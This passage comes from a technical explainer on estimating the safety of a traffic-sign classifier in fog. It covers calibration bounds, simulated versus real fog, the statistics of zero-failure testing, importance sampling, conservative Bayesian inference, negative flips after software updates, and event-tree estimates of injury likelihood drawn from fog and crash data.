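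For a foggy approach, the other 34.1% of cases may matter more. The study has no breakdown by defect, but cases with thick haze may well fall into a group with a higher bound. The wrapper also depends on measuring the haze, which an ordinary car can do only roughly. Small measurement errors can have large effects, because the tree has hard boundaries. Gerber and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 m to 15.1 m, which can move the case into a group with a very different bound. They tried five ways of smoothing the boundaries, but all made the wrapper slower and harder to interpret.

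The researchers also compared their method with simpler ways of combining the estimates for single images. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the actual outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer). They also measured overconfidence, the part of the Brier score due to estimates that were too low. Lower values are better for both measures.

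| Estimate for the voted label | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| The latest image's estimate | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| All the estimates multiplied together | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| The lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| The highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper with information about the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the error estimates from several images is correct only if the errors are independent. If each image has a 10% chance of error, multiplying gives 1% for two images and 0.1% for three, even if they all show the same sign through the same haze. Multiplication was about 140 times as overconfident as using the latest estimate, yet it had a slightly better Brier score. An analyst comparing the methods by that score alone would have chosen multiplication, the more dangerous of the two. Taking the highest estimate is the safest of the simple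 methods, but it often overstates the risk, so a car that relied on it might discard correct sign readings.

### Does the bound survive 28 copies?

The 99.9% confidence depends on the calibration samples being independent. The 109,760 samples came from only 392 physical signs, with ten images of each sign and 28 altered copies of each image. A bent or unusually worn sign is likely to be misread in many of its 280 samples. Groß and colleagues point out that errors within a series of images are related, but do not discuss the same problem between altered copies.

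In the worst case, the classifier would read either all copies of a sign correctly or none of them, so the researchers would have only 392 independent results. Even with no errors, the upper bound at 99.9% confidence would then be 1 − 0.001^(1/392), or about 1.7%, more than twice the published 0.72%. This case is too pessimistic, because one copy may have heavy haze and another none, and the classifier will often read one and misread the other. The correct bound depends on how closely the copies' errors agree, which the researchers could work out from their data.

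The wrapper's measured overconfidence was zero on the test set, which used 392 different signs. This makes 0.72% a believable estimate for signs of this kind under these simulated defects, but the claim of 99.9% confidence is too strong. A simple fix would be to calculate the bound by resampling whole signs, with all their copies, instead of single images.

The bound is also an average over many kinds of sign. The German collection has 43 kinds, so the calibration set had an average of about nine physical signs per kind. Nine signs are far too few to support a bound for a single kind, such as stop signs.

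### Simulated fog, fog chambers and real fog

Fog can't be scheduled for a test day, so most published results come from clear images with fog added by software. With this method, the engineer knows the visibility exactly, can reuse the labels from the clear images, and can repeat the test at 200 m, 100 m and 50 m. The value of the results depends on whether a classifier makes the same errors in simulated fog as it would on the road.

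Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, provide some of the best evidence on whether results in simulated fog hold in real fog. They added simulated fog to 270,000 images from Waymo's cars and trained detectors to find vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In simulated fog, detectors trained on it beat those trained only on clear images. On 1,140 images of real fog, the order reversed. The detector trained on clear images had an average precision of 0.065 out of 1, compared with 0.063 for one trained on fog of a single density and 0.059 for one trained on mixed densities.

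All three scores are very poor, and the real images also came from a different part of the world, so fog was not the only difference. Still, an engineer who chose between these detectors based on simulated fog would have chosen wrongly. Training on real data helped far more, and a detector trained on roughly 800 of the real foggy images scored 0.255 on held-out images from the same set. Training on simulated fog first raised this to 0.279 at best, and lowered it with some sets of simulated images and some training settings.

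Mohamed and Huang also asked 22 people to compare their simulated fog with an older simulation. They found the new fog more realistic in 93% of comparisons, but it did not produce better detectors. Fog that looks right to an engineer may therefore be a poor test for a neural network. Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result from their simulated scenes against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

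Fog chambers allow a more direct check, because they contain real droplets and instruments that measure visibility. Cerema, a French public research body, runs one in Clermont-Ferrand. According to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), it is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high, and can produce droplets with a mean diameter of 2 or 6 micrometres.

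A 30 m chamber is too short to test a sign at 72 m, but engineers can scale the test down. With a visibility of 42 m, a sign at 30 m loses as much contrast as one at 72 m when visibility is 100 m. A sign 31 cm across would look the same size to the camera at 30 m as a 75 cm sign at 72 m. The test would still leave out the car's motion, and the light inside a chamber differs from daylight on an open road.

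Comparisons between chambers and simulations have found differences in both images and detection scores. *SynFog* (2024) compares photographs taken in a small, dark, lamp-lit chamber with simulated images of the same scene. As the fog thickened, images made with the usual haze formula stopped tracking the photographs, while images from a fuller simulation of the light and camera continued to track them. The formula assumes even daylight, so this result is mainly a warning about night tests. In *SWEET*, Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin (2023) also found differences in contrast between simple fog models and a detailed simulation of light paths, and they warn that these differences can strongly affect obstacle detection.

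Simulation can also underestimate a detector's performance in fog. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* reports that a pedestrian detector scored between 6% and 13% lower in simulated fog than in Cerema's chamber. Because the error can go in either direction, an analyst can't correct a simulated result by adding a standard safety margin. It would be better to photograph some signs in real fog of measured visibility, simulate the same fog on clear photographs of the same signs, and compare the classifier's errors one by one. If it fails on the same signs at about the same distances, the simulation is good enough to explore conditions that the engineers have not met on the road.

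### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on sign detection in bad weather report high scores, but few give separate results for fog. *CW-DETR*, published in January 2026, reports an average precision of 94.4% on Chinese road images that cover cloud, fog, night, rain, snow and sun, up from 89.9% for the detector it builds on. The test set had only about 200 images, so perhaps a few dozen showed fog. The detector sorts signs into three groups (prohibitory, mandatory and warning), so it cannot tell a stop sign from a no-overtaking sign.

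*ESA-YOLO* (November 2025) reports 81.7% on a different selection of images from the same collection. It also reports that the detector found 73.2% of the signs, so it missed more than a quarter. The second figure is more useful for a hazard analysis, though it too covers all conditions.

*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025) reports results for fog separately, and they suggest that fog reduces detection of signs more than detection of larger objects. The detection score for vehicles fell from 0.60 in default conditions to 0.52 in fog, while the score for traffic signs fell from 0.31 to 0.13. Adding AI-generated bad-weather images to the training data raised the score for signs in fog only to 0.14, an increase within the margin of error. Results for vehicles, including those of Mohamed and Huang, may therefore be too optimistic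 if applied to signs.

Dehazing, or using software to remove fog from an image before detection, seems to help less than training on foggy images. *Vision-Based Perception of UAV Targets Under Synthetic Fog* tested dehazing on a drone detector trained only on clear images, and found that it recovered part of the lost performance, mostly in moderate and severe fog. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that training on bad-weather images was generally more effective than cleaning the images first. For traffic signs, *Multi-scale attentional feature fusion-based traffic sign detection* reports better detection in fog after dehazing, but its discussion of the weather results gives no figures.

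The closest published figure to a miss rate per approach comes from Qualcomm. In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested a system on 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries. It missed 0.49% of the signs overall, 0.52% in clear weather and 0.72% in fog. The roads and the fog were real, and the system tracked each sign over many frames, as a car would.

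The 0.72% is still likely to be too low for the car in the example. The system used lidar as well as a camera, and the test checked only whether it found a sign, not whether it identified the sign or did so by a deadline. Lazar and colleagues don't state the visibility, so "fog" could mean anything from thin haze to dense fog, and they don't give a rate of phantom signs in fog. The type of road made more difference than the fog. The system missed 0.32% of signs in towns and 1.16% on motorways, where cars pass them faster. It did better in heavy snow than in clear weather, which the researchers attributed to slower driving. If drivers also slowed down in the fog, the system had more time to find each sign than it would in a car holding 80 km/h.

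The fog result comes from 1,629 sequences, or about 18 hours of driving if they were of average length. It also depends on annotators having labelled every sign. Lazar and colleagues warn that annotators find distant signs hard to confirm at night, and fog must cause the same difficulty. If the system and the annotator both miss a sign, it isn't counted, and the measured miss rate is too low. Engineers can prevent this by first driving the route on a clear day and recording where every sign is.

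## How much testing a low error rate requires

Suppose engineers drive up to stop signs in fog 100 times, and the system confirms the sign in time on every approach. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate could easily be higher. A system that misses 1% of signs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 approaches without an error.

### The bound from a test without errors

If the system makes a hazardous error on a share p of approaches, and the approaches are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n approaches is (1 − p)^n. The engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once that chance is 5% or less:

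(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 1% this gives 299 approaches, and for 0.1% it gives 2,995. When p is small, the number is close to 3/p, so showing an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many approaches.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with an error rate of 1% or more would show at least one error in 299 approaches at least 95% of the time. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, 69 error-free approaches are enough to support the 1% claim. A supplier who reports an error rate "below 1%" should therefore also report the confidence level.

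### When some errors occur

Even a good system will often fail a test that allows no errors. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, there is a 78% chance of at least one error in 299 approaches. The engineers can still support the 1% claim, but they need more approaches. With k errors in n approaches, the exact binomial bound is the value of p at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only 5%:

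Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n approaches go wrong.

| Errors seen | Approaches needed to show a rate below 1% | Approaches needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

The same formula applies to poor results. Confirmation was late or missing in 30 of 500 approaches, an observed rate of 6%, which supports a claim that the true rate is below about 8%.

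Engineers have to choose the number of approaches and the number of permitted errors before testing starts. If they respond to an error by restarting the test with the same software, they give a bad system extra chances to pass. A system with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 approaches without an error, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three such tests.

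### Waiting for fog

If a car meets one stop sign per hour and spends 0.5% of its driving time in fog, it approaches a stop sign in fog once every 200 hours. Collecting 299 such approaches takes 59,800 hours of ordinary driving, or about a year for 20 cars that each drive eight hours a day. The 0.1% claim would take the same cars about ten years.

Those totals cover fog of every thickness. If only one foggy approach in ten happens at a visibility near 100 m, testing the same claim for that band takes ten times as long.

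Engineers count needless stops per hour. If the car drives T hours without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 foggy hours therefore takes 3,000 foggy hours without a needless stop, which would take 600,000 hours of ordinary driving to accumulate.

### Why driving cannot prove the harm rate

Counting injuries instead of testing the classifier would measure the outcome that matters, but it would require a great deal of driving. To show that the control injures someone less than once in ten million hours, a carmaker would need about 30 million hours without an injury. With 1,000 cars each driving eight hours a day, that would take more than ten years. If one injury occurred, the requirement would rise to about 47 million hours.

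Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, which means an average of one failure in ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

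In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini calculated what someone with no other knowledge of a system can conclude from its failure-free record. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is 50%. To expect a 50% chance of ten million hours without an injury, that person would first have to observe ten million injury-free hours.

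Fixing faults as they are found doesn't remove the need for very long testing. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later repair tends to improve reliability less.

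Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

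Injury rates take less driving to test because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to compare overall injury rates. But their figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles is one every 52,000 hours at 25 mph. A limit of one per ten million hours is almost 200 times stricter. The limit for a single function has to be stricter because that function is only one of many sources of risk in a car.

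Analysts therefore measure how often the classifier misses a sign, which happens much more often than an injury, and calculate the probabilities for the rest of the chain. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for reducing the amount of testing that automatic emergency braking needs. The supplier Continental funded the project. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in every method and concluded that none could fully replace road testing.

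### Going where the fog is

The simplest way to save time is to seek out fog instead of waiting for it. If a team watches the forecast, drives out when fog forms and passes six stop signs an hour, it can collect 299 approaches in 50 hours of fog.

Engineers can test a system much faster than it runs in use if its inputs are rare and each takes little time to test. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli calculated an expected test time of 16 days. For flight-control software, which handles about ten inputs a second and so can't be tested much faster than it runs in use, they calculated more than a million years. A foggy stop sign is also a rare event that takes seconds to test, provided the engineers count each approach to a sign as one input, rather than each camera frame.

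The method assumes that the signs and fog chosen for testing resemble those that customers will encounter. If a team always tests in the same foggy valley, it learns mostly about the signs in that valley.

Concentrating tests on difficult conditions is also not always the best way to find faults. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compared such targeted testing mathematically with random driving in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. If a fault appears in only one kind of situation, targeted testing does better when that situation makes up a larger share of the tests than it does of driving on the road. Targeted tests would almost certainly meet this condition for a weakness in fog, but a team that spread its tests over hundreds of rare situations could miss a fault that appears on ordinary roads.

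### Importance sampling in simulation

A simulator can produce as much fog as the engineers want. With importance sampling, they simulate the conditions in which they expect failures more often than those conditions occur in reality, then weight each result to correct for the difference.

For example, suppose 2% of foggy approaches take place in thick fog. In 10,000 random simulations, only about 200 would be in thick fog. The engineers instead run 5,000 in thick fog and 5,000 in thinner fog. Each thick-fog result gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each thin-fog result a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If the system misses 250 signs in thick fog and 5 in thin fog, the estimated miss rate is

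(250 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96) / 10,000 ≈ 0.2%.

Without the weights, the estimate would be 2.6%. Each thin-fog miss counts 49 times as much as a thick-fog one, so a few heavily weighted results can dominate the estimate if the engineers guessed wrongly about where failures occur. If they never simulate some condition, such as dew on the sign, the estimate omits any failures in that condition.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports finding rare failures in a commercial self-driving lorry system where plain random simulation found none. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026) already used related techniques, but said that scenarios with many variables limit these techniques. Testing visibility alone is manageable, but covering its combinations with sun height, sign angle, dirt, speed and background is much harder.

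The estimate also describes the simulator's fog, and running more simulations cannot correct a difference between simulated and real fog. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises their confidence to 91%, and they reach 95% only after improving the simulator.

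They then run 50,000 scenarios and get a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0%, which is narrow but excludes the 3.4% measured on the road. The interval accounts only for random sampling error within the simulator, and the road figure is still based on 17 events.

### Starting from earlier evidence

Engineers usually begin a road test with results from fog chambers, simulations and similar classifiers. Bayesian methods can combine these results with those of the test, but they normally need a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible error rate. When a test shows few errors or none, the estimated error rate can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

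Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, set out, the analyst states only a confidence θ that the error rate is no higher than a target ε. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one. After n approaches without an error, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

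θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

In the least favourable case, a system that meets the target only just meets it, and one that doesn't has an error rate just above p, where the failure is hardest to detect. The table applies the formula to the stop sign, with a target error rate of 0.1% and a requirement of 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%.

| Confidence before the test that the target is met | Error-free approaches needed |
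|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The ordinary calculation gives 299, so strong earlier evidence removes the need for most of the testing, while weak evidence increases the amount required. Zhao, Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles. The distance fell to 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million with 10% confidence.

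One error removes most of the benefit. If the analyst also assumes that no system of this kind can have an error rate below 0.01%, a single miss raises the requirement from 83 approaches to 539, more than the 473 in the ordinary calculation. The least favourable case is then a system so good that an error would be very unlikely, so the miss is stronger evidence that the system is bad.

The log should also record which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a classifier that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. An analyst who knows only that one failure occurred may conclude that a modest amount of further testing will restore confidence. In one of the paper's examples, an analysis that distinguished the two kinds of failure required about a thousand times as much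 further testing.

The method's main weakness is that it depends on the engineers' 90% confidence being justified. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. If the engineers' confidence comes from a simulator with unrealistic fog, that error carries over into the result, however conservative the rest of the calculation is.

### Weighting by the mix of conditions

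A single error rate for "fog" depends on how much of each kind of fog the test contained. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester could correctly report an accuracy of 94% using mostly cat pictures or 86% using mostly dog pictures.

The remedy is to weight the result for each visibility band by how often customers drive in those conditions. The shares and miss rates here are illustrative.

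| Fog | Share of foggy approaches | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Medium | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Thick | 5% | 10% | 0.50% |
| All fog | 100% | | 0.82% |

An unweighted test with equal numbers of approaches in each band would give 3.7%. The weighted figure depends on the shares being right, especially the thick-fog share. If that share is 10% instead of 5%, with thin fog at 65%, the total rises to 1.3%. Few carmakers will know the thick-fog share precisely, so it makes sense to calculate the result for a range of mixes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this for groups of language models, using a log of past tasks to set the range.

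Evidence from one condition can also count partly towards another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven in a city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. With 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 summer ones. The argument works only from harder conditions to easier ones, so tests at a visibility of 100 m can partly support a claim about 200 m, but not the reverse.

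### Approaches that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the approaches are independent. Counting approaches rather than frames avoids the strong correlation between frames, but approaches can also be correlated.

Repeated passes at one sign cause the same problem as the altered copies of sign photographs in the study by Groß and colleagues. If the 300 approaches are ten passes at each of 30 signs, then in the worst case a test without errors shows only that the error rate is below 9.5%, rather than below 1%. For less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the number of approaches by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per sign and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 approaches count as only about 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5%. But the engineers can't estimate ρ from a test without errors, because it doesn't show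 how errors cluster. They would do better to visit 300 different signs on many foggy days.

Doubt about whether test results are independent can make a long error-free record less convincing. Salako and Muhammad modelled an analyst with this doubt. As error-free results accumulated, the guaranteed confidence in an error rate below 1% first rose and then fell towards zero. A very long error-free run can mean that the classifier is good or that conditions stayed easy throughout.

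### What a software update does to the evidence

Engineers will probably retrain the classifier during a year-long test programme. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. An update may lower the average error rate and still introduce new errors.

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a classifier got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. An update that reduces misses from 100 to 80 in 10,000 approaches may have corrected 50 old errors and added 30 new ones, perhaps all at one type of junction. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, and they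 can affect images that the old version classified with high confidence. Adding a 41st sign to the list could therefore make the classifier worse at recognizing stop signs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of the evidence from an old version still counts for a new one. In their example, the old version of a car needed 69 million miles of testing, given strong prior confidence. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the strong prior confidence was in the old version and applies to the new one only through the engineers' belief that they haven't made things worse.

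A sign classifier is easier to retest than a whole driving system. If the engineers kept the camera recordings, they can run the new version on every old foggy approach in a few hours and examine each negative flip. This works as long as the camera is the same and the classifier's output doesn't affect the approach before the deadline. Recordings used to train the new version or to choose between candidates no longer provide an independent test, so the engineers need to set aside some foggy approaches that no developer has seen.

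## Calculating the likelihood of injury

To get from a rate of missed signs to a rate of injuries, the analyst adds the rest of the harm pathway, usually with an event tree. The tree starts from one event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. Each branch has a probability, given that the earlier events on its path have happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the likelihood of the outcome at its end.

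Suppose a million cars have the speed and stop control, and each drives 300 hours a year and meets one stop sign per hour. That makes 300 million approaches a year. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Probability | Cases left per year |
|---|---|---|
| The car approaches a stop sign | one per hour | 300,000,000 |
| The approach is in fog | 0.5% | 1,500,000 |
| The system misses the sign or confirms it too late | 4% | 60,000 |
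| The driver does not correct the error | 10% | 6,000 |
| A crossing vehicle is in conflict with the car | 5% | 300 |
| The conflict causes an injury | 50% | 150 |

For one car, the calculation is

1 × 0.005 × 0.04 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour,

or one injury every two million hours of driving.

Drivers compensate for 54,000 of the 60,000 missed signs. The other 6,000 are hazards, because the car enters the junction without stopping, but in 5,700 of these cases nobody is in the way. That leaves 300 hazardous events, half of which injure someone.

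If drivers come to rely on the control and fail to correct half of the misses instead of a tenth, injuries rise from 150 to 750 a year. In a driverless car nobody corrects any of them, and the total is 1,500 with exactly the same classifier. (A real driverless car would normally have a map and other sensors to fall back on, which would need branches of their own.)

### The medical-device version

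ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, does the same calculation with fewer terms. It splits the probability of harm into P₁, the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂, the probability that the situation leads to harm. In the stop-sign tree, P₁ is one in a million per hour and P₂ is 50%.

An OpenRegulatory template for medical software gives the example of a classifier that predicts whether someone has Covid. An infected user gets a wrong prediction, believes they are healthy, and the disease progresses. The template treats the wrong prediction as the hazard, whereas for the traffic-sign classifier a wrong classification is only a possible cause of a hazard. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, notes that this type of hazard often confuses manufacturers, because incorrect information cannot harm anyone directly.

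The template gives P₁ as 1% and suggests estimating it from how common Covid is among users. That figure assumes the classifier has already made a wrong prediction, so the analyst still has to account for how often it is wrong. Suppose 100,000 people use the classifier, 1,000 of them are infected, and it misses 10% of infections. Then 100 people wrongly believe they are healthy, and P₁ is 0.1% per user. If 5% of those 100 people become seriously ill because they delayed treatment, five people are harmed.

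The split is convenient because engineers can estimate P₁ and doctors can estimate P₂. But doctors have to estimate P₂ for the patients the classifier misses. If it misses mostly mild infections, an estimate based on all Covid patients will be too high. ISO (2026) published guidance in June on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning, but it excludes large language models and other generative AI.

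### How often cars are in fog

Weather stations have the longest records of fog, defined as visibility below 1 km. *Dutch fog* (Izett, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2019) analysed hourly records from 15 stations in the Netherlands between 1955 and 2000. About 9% of observations were foggy in 1958, but 4% in 1959. Some stations had twice as much fog as others, a difference of more than 200 hours a year, even though the country is small and mostly flat. Even two stations 7 km apart differed by 10% in most years. Three quarters of the fog occurred in autumn and winter.

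The frequency of fog also changes over the decades. Sporre, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Changes in Fog Frequency at Swedish Airports and its Potential Drivers*, found fog in 2–4% of observations a year at most of the 12 airports they studied. Since 2000 it has become about half as common in southern Sweden, but more common at three northern airports. Averaging the whole record for the south would therefore overestimate how common fog is there today.

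The 0.5% in the event tree is well below these figures, partly because fog is most common when few people are driving. Fog peaks between 3 and 6 am at most of the Swedish airports. If a place has fog for 6% of the night and 1% of the day, and nights and days are equally long, a weather station there would record fog 3.5% of the time. But a car that does a tenth of its driving at night would spend only 1.5% of its driving time in fog.

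The figure also depends on what counts as fog. When visibility is 900 m, a stop sign 72 m away keeps 79% of its contrast, and the classifier will probably read it. The fog share and the miss rate must therefore use the same definition of fog. If an analyst took a 3% fog share from a weather station and multiplied it by a 4% miss rate from tests in much thicker fog, the estimate would rise from 150 injuries to 900.

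A national average for fog can be wrong for stop signs. Izett and colleagues found less fog near the coast and near cities. At Rotterdam's airport, the type of fog that forms on calm, clear nights occurred less than half as often as expected when the wind blew from the city. Rural junctions may therefore be foggier than the average road. Roadside weather stations are closer to the traffic than airports are, but stations several kilometres apart can still miss a bank of fog in a dip.

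### Signs, drivers and crossing traffic

The number of stop signs a car passes per hour is probably the easiest factor to estimate accurately. Maps show where the signs are, and trip records show how often cars pass them. However, maps can be out of date, and an average hides the difference between a motorway commuter and a rural postal worker.

The miss rate comes from tests in fog, subject to the statistical limits of any test for a rare error. To estimate the driver's response, analysts can use simulator studies or records of drivers braking when the control did not. Either source may overestimate how well drivers respond, because people in a simulator know that someone is watching, and carmakers' test drivers have more training than customers. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, 10% is a generous assumption, since a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has too little room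 left to stop.

Traffic counts give the probability of a conflict. If crossing vehicles arrive at random, at an average of q per hour, and a conflict occurs when one arrives within a window of τ seconds, then

P(conflict) = 1 − exp(−qτ / 3600).

With a 3 s window, the 5% in the tree corresponds to about 62 crossing vehicles an hour. The probability would be 18% at 240 vehicles an hour and 0.5% at 6. The analyst needs the traffic count for the hours when fog occurs, which may be much lower than the daily average.

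### What crash records can supply

Crash statistics are the usual source for the probability of injury. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, the US had an average of 32,871 crashes a year in low visibility between 2019 and 2023, in which 11,292 people were hurt and 488 died. These figures cover crashes in smoke, dust and blowing snow as well as fog.

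That works out at 0.34 people injured per crash, which looks low beside the 50% in the tree, but the average includes minor bumps, while the tree covers a car driving into the path of crossing traffic at up to 80 km/h. However, the 50% also has to allow for near misses, which crash records leave out. The records are therefore only a rough check on this factor.

Crashes in fog are unusually deadly. According to Federal Highway Administration figures, about 15 people die per 1,000 crashes in low visibility, compared with 5 per 1,000 for all weather-related crashes. The AAA Foundation, a US road safety charity, found 17.3 deaths per 1,000 crashes in fog between 2010 and 2014. After adjusting for other factors that affect severity, it found 155% more deaths per crash in fog than in clear weather. An analyst who counts all injuries alike would miss this difference.

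Crashes caused by fog are hard to count. *Driving Blind* (Ashley, Strader and colleagues, 2015) covers fatal crashes in the US from 1994 to 2011. Police noted fog at 8,975 of them, or about 500 a year, but also noted that the weather obscured a driver's view in only 1,204, or about 67 a year. The larger count may include crashes unrelated to the fog, such as one caused by a driver looking at a phone. The smaller count is too low, partly because police forms in Mississippi and Montana had no field for an obscured view. It also omits a 72-vehicle pile-up in smoke and fog in Florida that killed five people in 2008.

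The records do show when and where the problem is worst. Ashley and colleagues found that December and January accounted for 28% of deaths in crashes where fog, smoke or dust obscured a driver's view, but only 16% of all road deaths. Deaths in these crashes peaked between 5 and 8 am, when fog overlaps with morning traffic. *Hidden Highways*, a review of 23 years of US data, reports that crashes in fog and smoke are especially common on undivided rural highways, the kind of road in the running example.

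### When fog changes several factors at once

The multiplication is correct as long as each probability describes the cases that reached that branch. The driver's 10% should therefore be the share of the classifier's misses in fog that drivers fail to correct. If an analyst has only an average over all foggy approaches, using it assumes that the driver's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. Fault tree analysis makes a similar assumption, since the standard method treats the basic causes as independent (Adee, 2023, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*).

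In reality, thick fog hides the sign from the camera and the driver at once. The next table splits the foggy approaches into two groups, again with illustrative numbers. The averages are still 4% for the classifier and 10% for the driver.

| Fog | Share of foggy approaches | System misses the sign | Driver fails to correct a miss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinner | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Thick | 10% | 22% | 55% | 12.1% |
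| All fog | 100% | 4% | 10% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.4%, less than a third of the correct 1.3%. Correcting this raises the estimated annual total from 150 injuries to about 490, although neither the classifier nor the drivers are any worse on average. The driver's branch should be 1.3 / 4, or about 33%, because most of the signs the system misses are in fog where the driver can't see them either.

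Fog also affects the later branches. The Federal Highway Administration reports that average speeds on US freeways fall by 10–12% in low visibility. If vehicles at the junction slow by 12%, they take longer to clear it, so the conflict window grows from 3 s to 3.4 s and the probability of a conflict rises from 5% to 5.7%. Lighter traffic would lower that probability. The crossing driver also sees the car later and has less chance to avoid it. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, concludes that slower driving only partly makes up for poor visibility. It adds that most research on fog and road safety is fairly old, and that it knows of no recent review.

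Crash rates rise steeply as visibility falls. Saba, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure-Enabled Risk Assessment of Hazardous Road Conditions on Rural Roads*, took rates from earlier research: 0.685 crashes per million vehicle miles in clear conditions, 4.95 when visibility is 50–100 m, and 18.70 when it is below 50 m. They combined these with rates for dry, wet, snowy and icy roads by assuming that visibility and grip affect crash risk independently, which they acknowledge is a simplification. On that assumption, the two increases in risk multiply, and a crash is about 129 times as likely on ice in the thickest fog as on a dry road in clear weather. Their case study used synthetic data, so it could not test the assumption. The true ratio may be lower, if drivers on ice are already going so slowly that fog adds little risk, or it may be higher.

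Bayesian networks, which Adee's team also used to look for unlisted triggering conditions, let an analyst include such links. For the stop sign, arrows would run from the thickness of the fog to the classifier, the supervising driver, the crossing traffic and the crossing driver. Each of these has a table of its probabilities at every level of fog, and software adds up the combinations, as in the table above. The software can also work backwards from a failure to the conditions in which it probably happened. In the example, only 10% of foggy approaches are in thick fog, but they account for 93% of the cases in which both the system and the driver fail, which is a good reason to spend most of the test days in thick fog.

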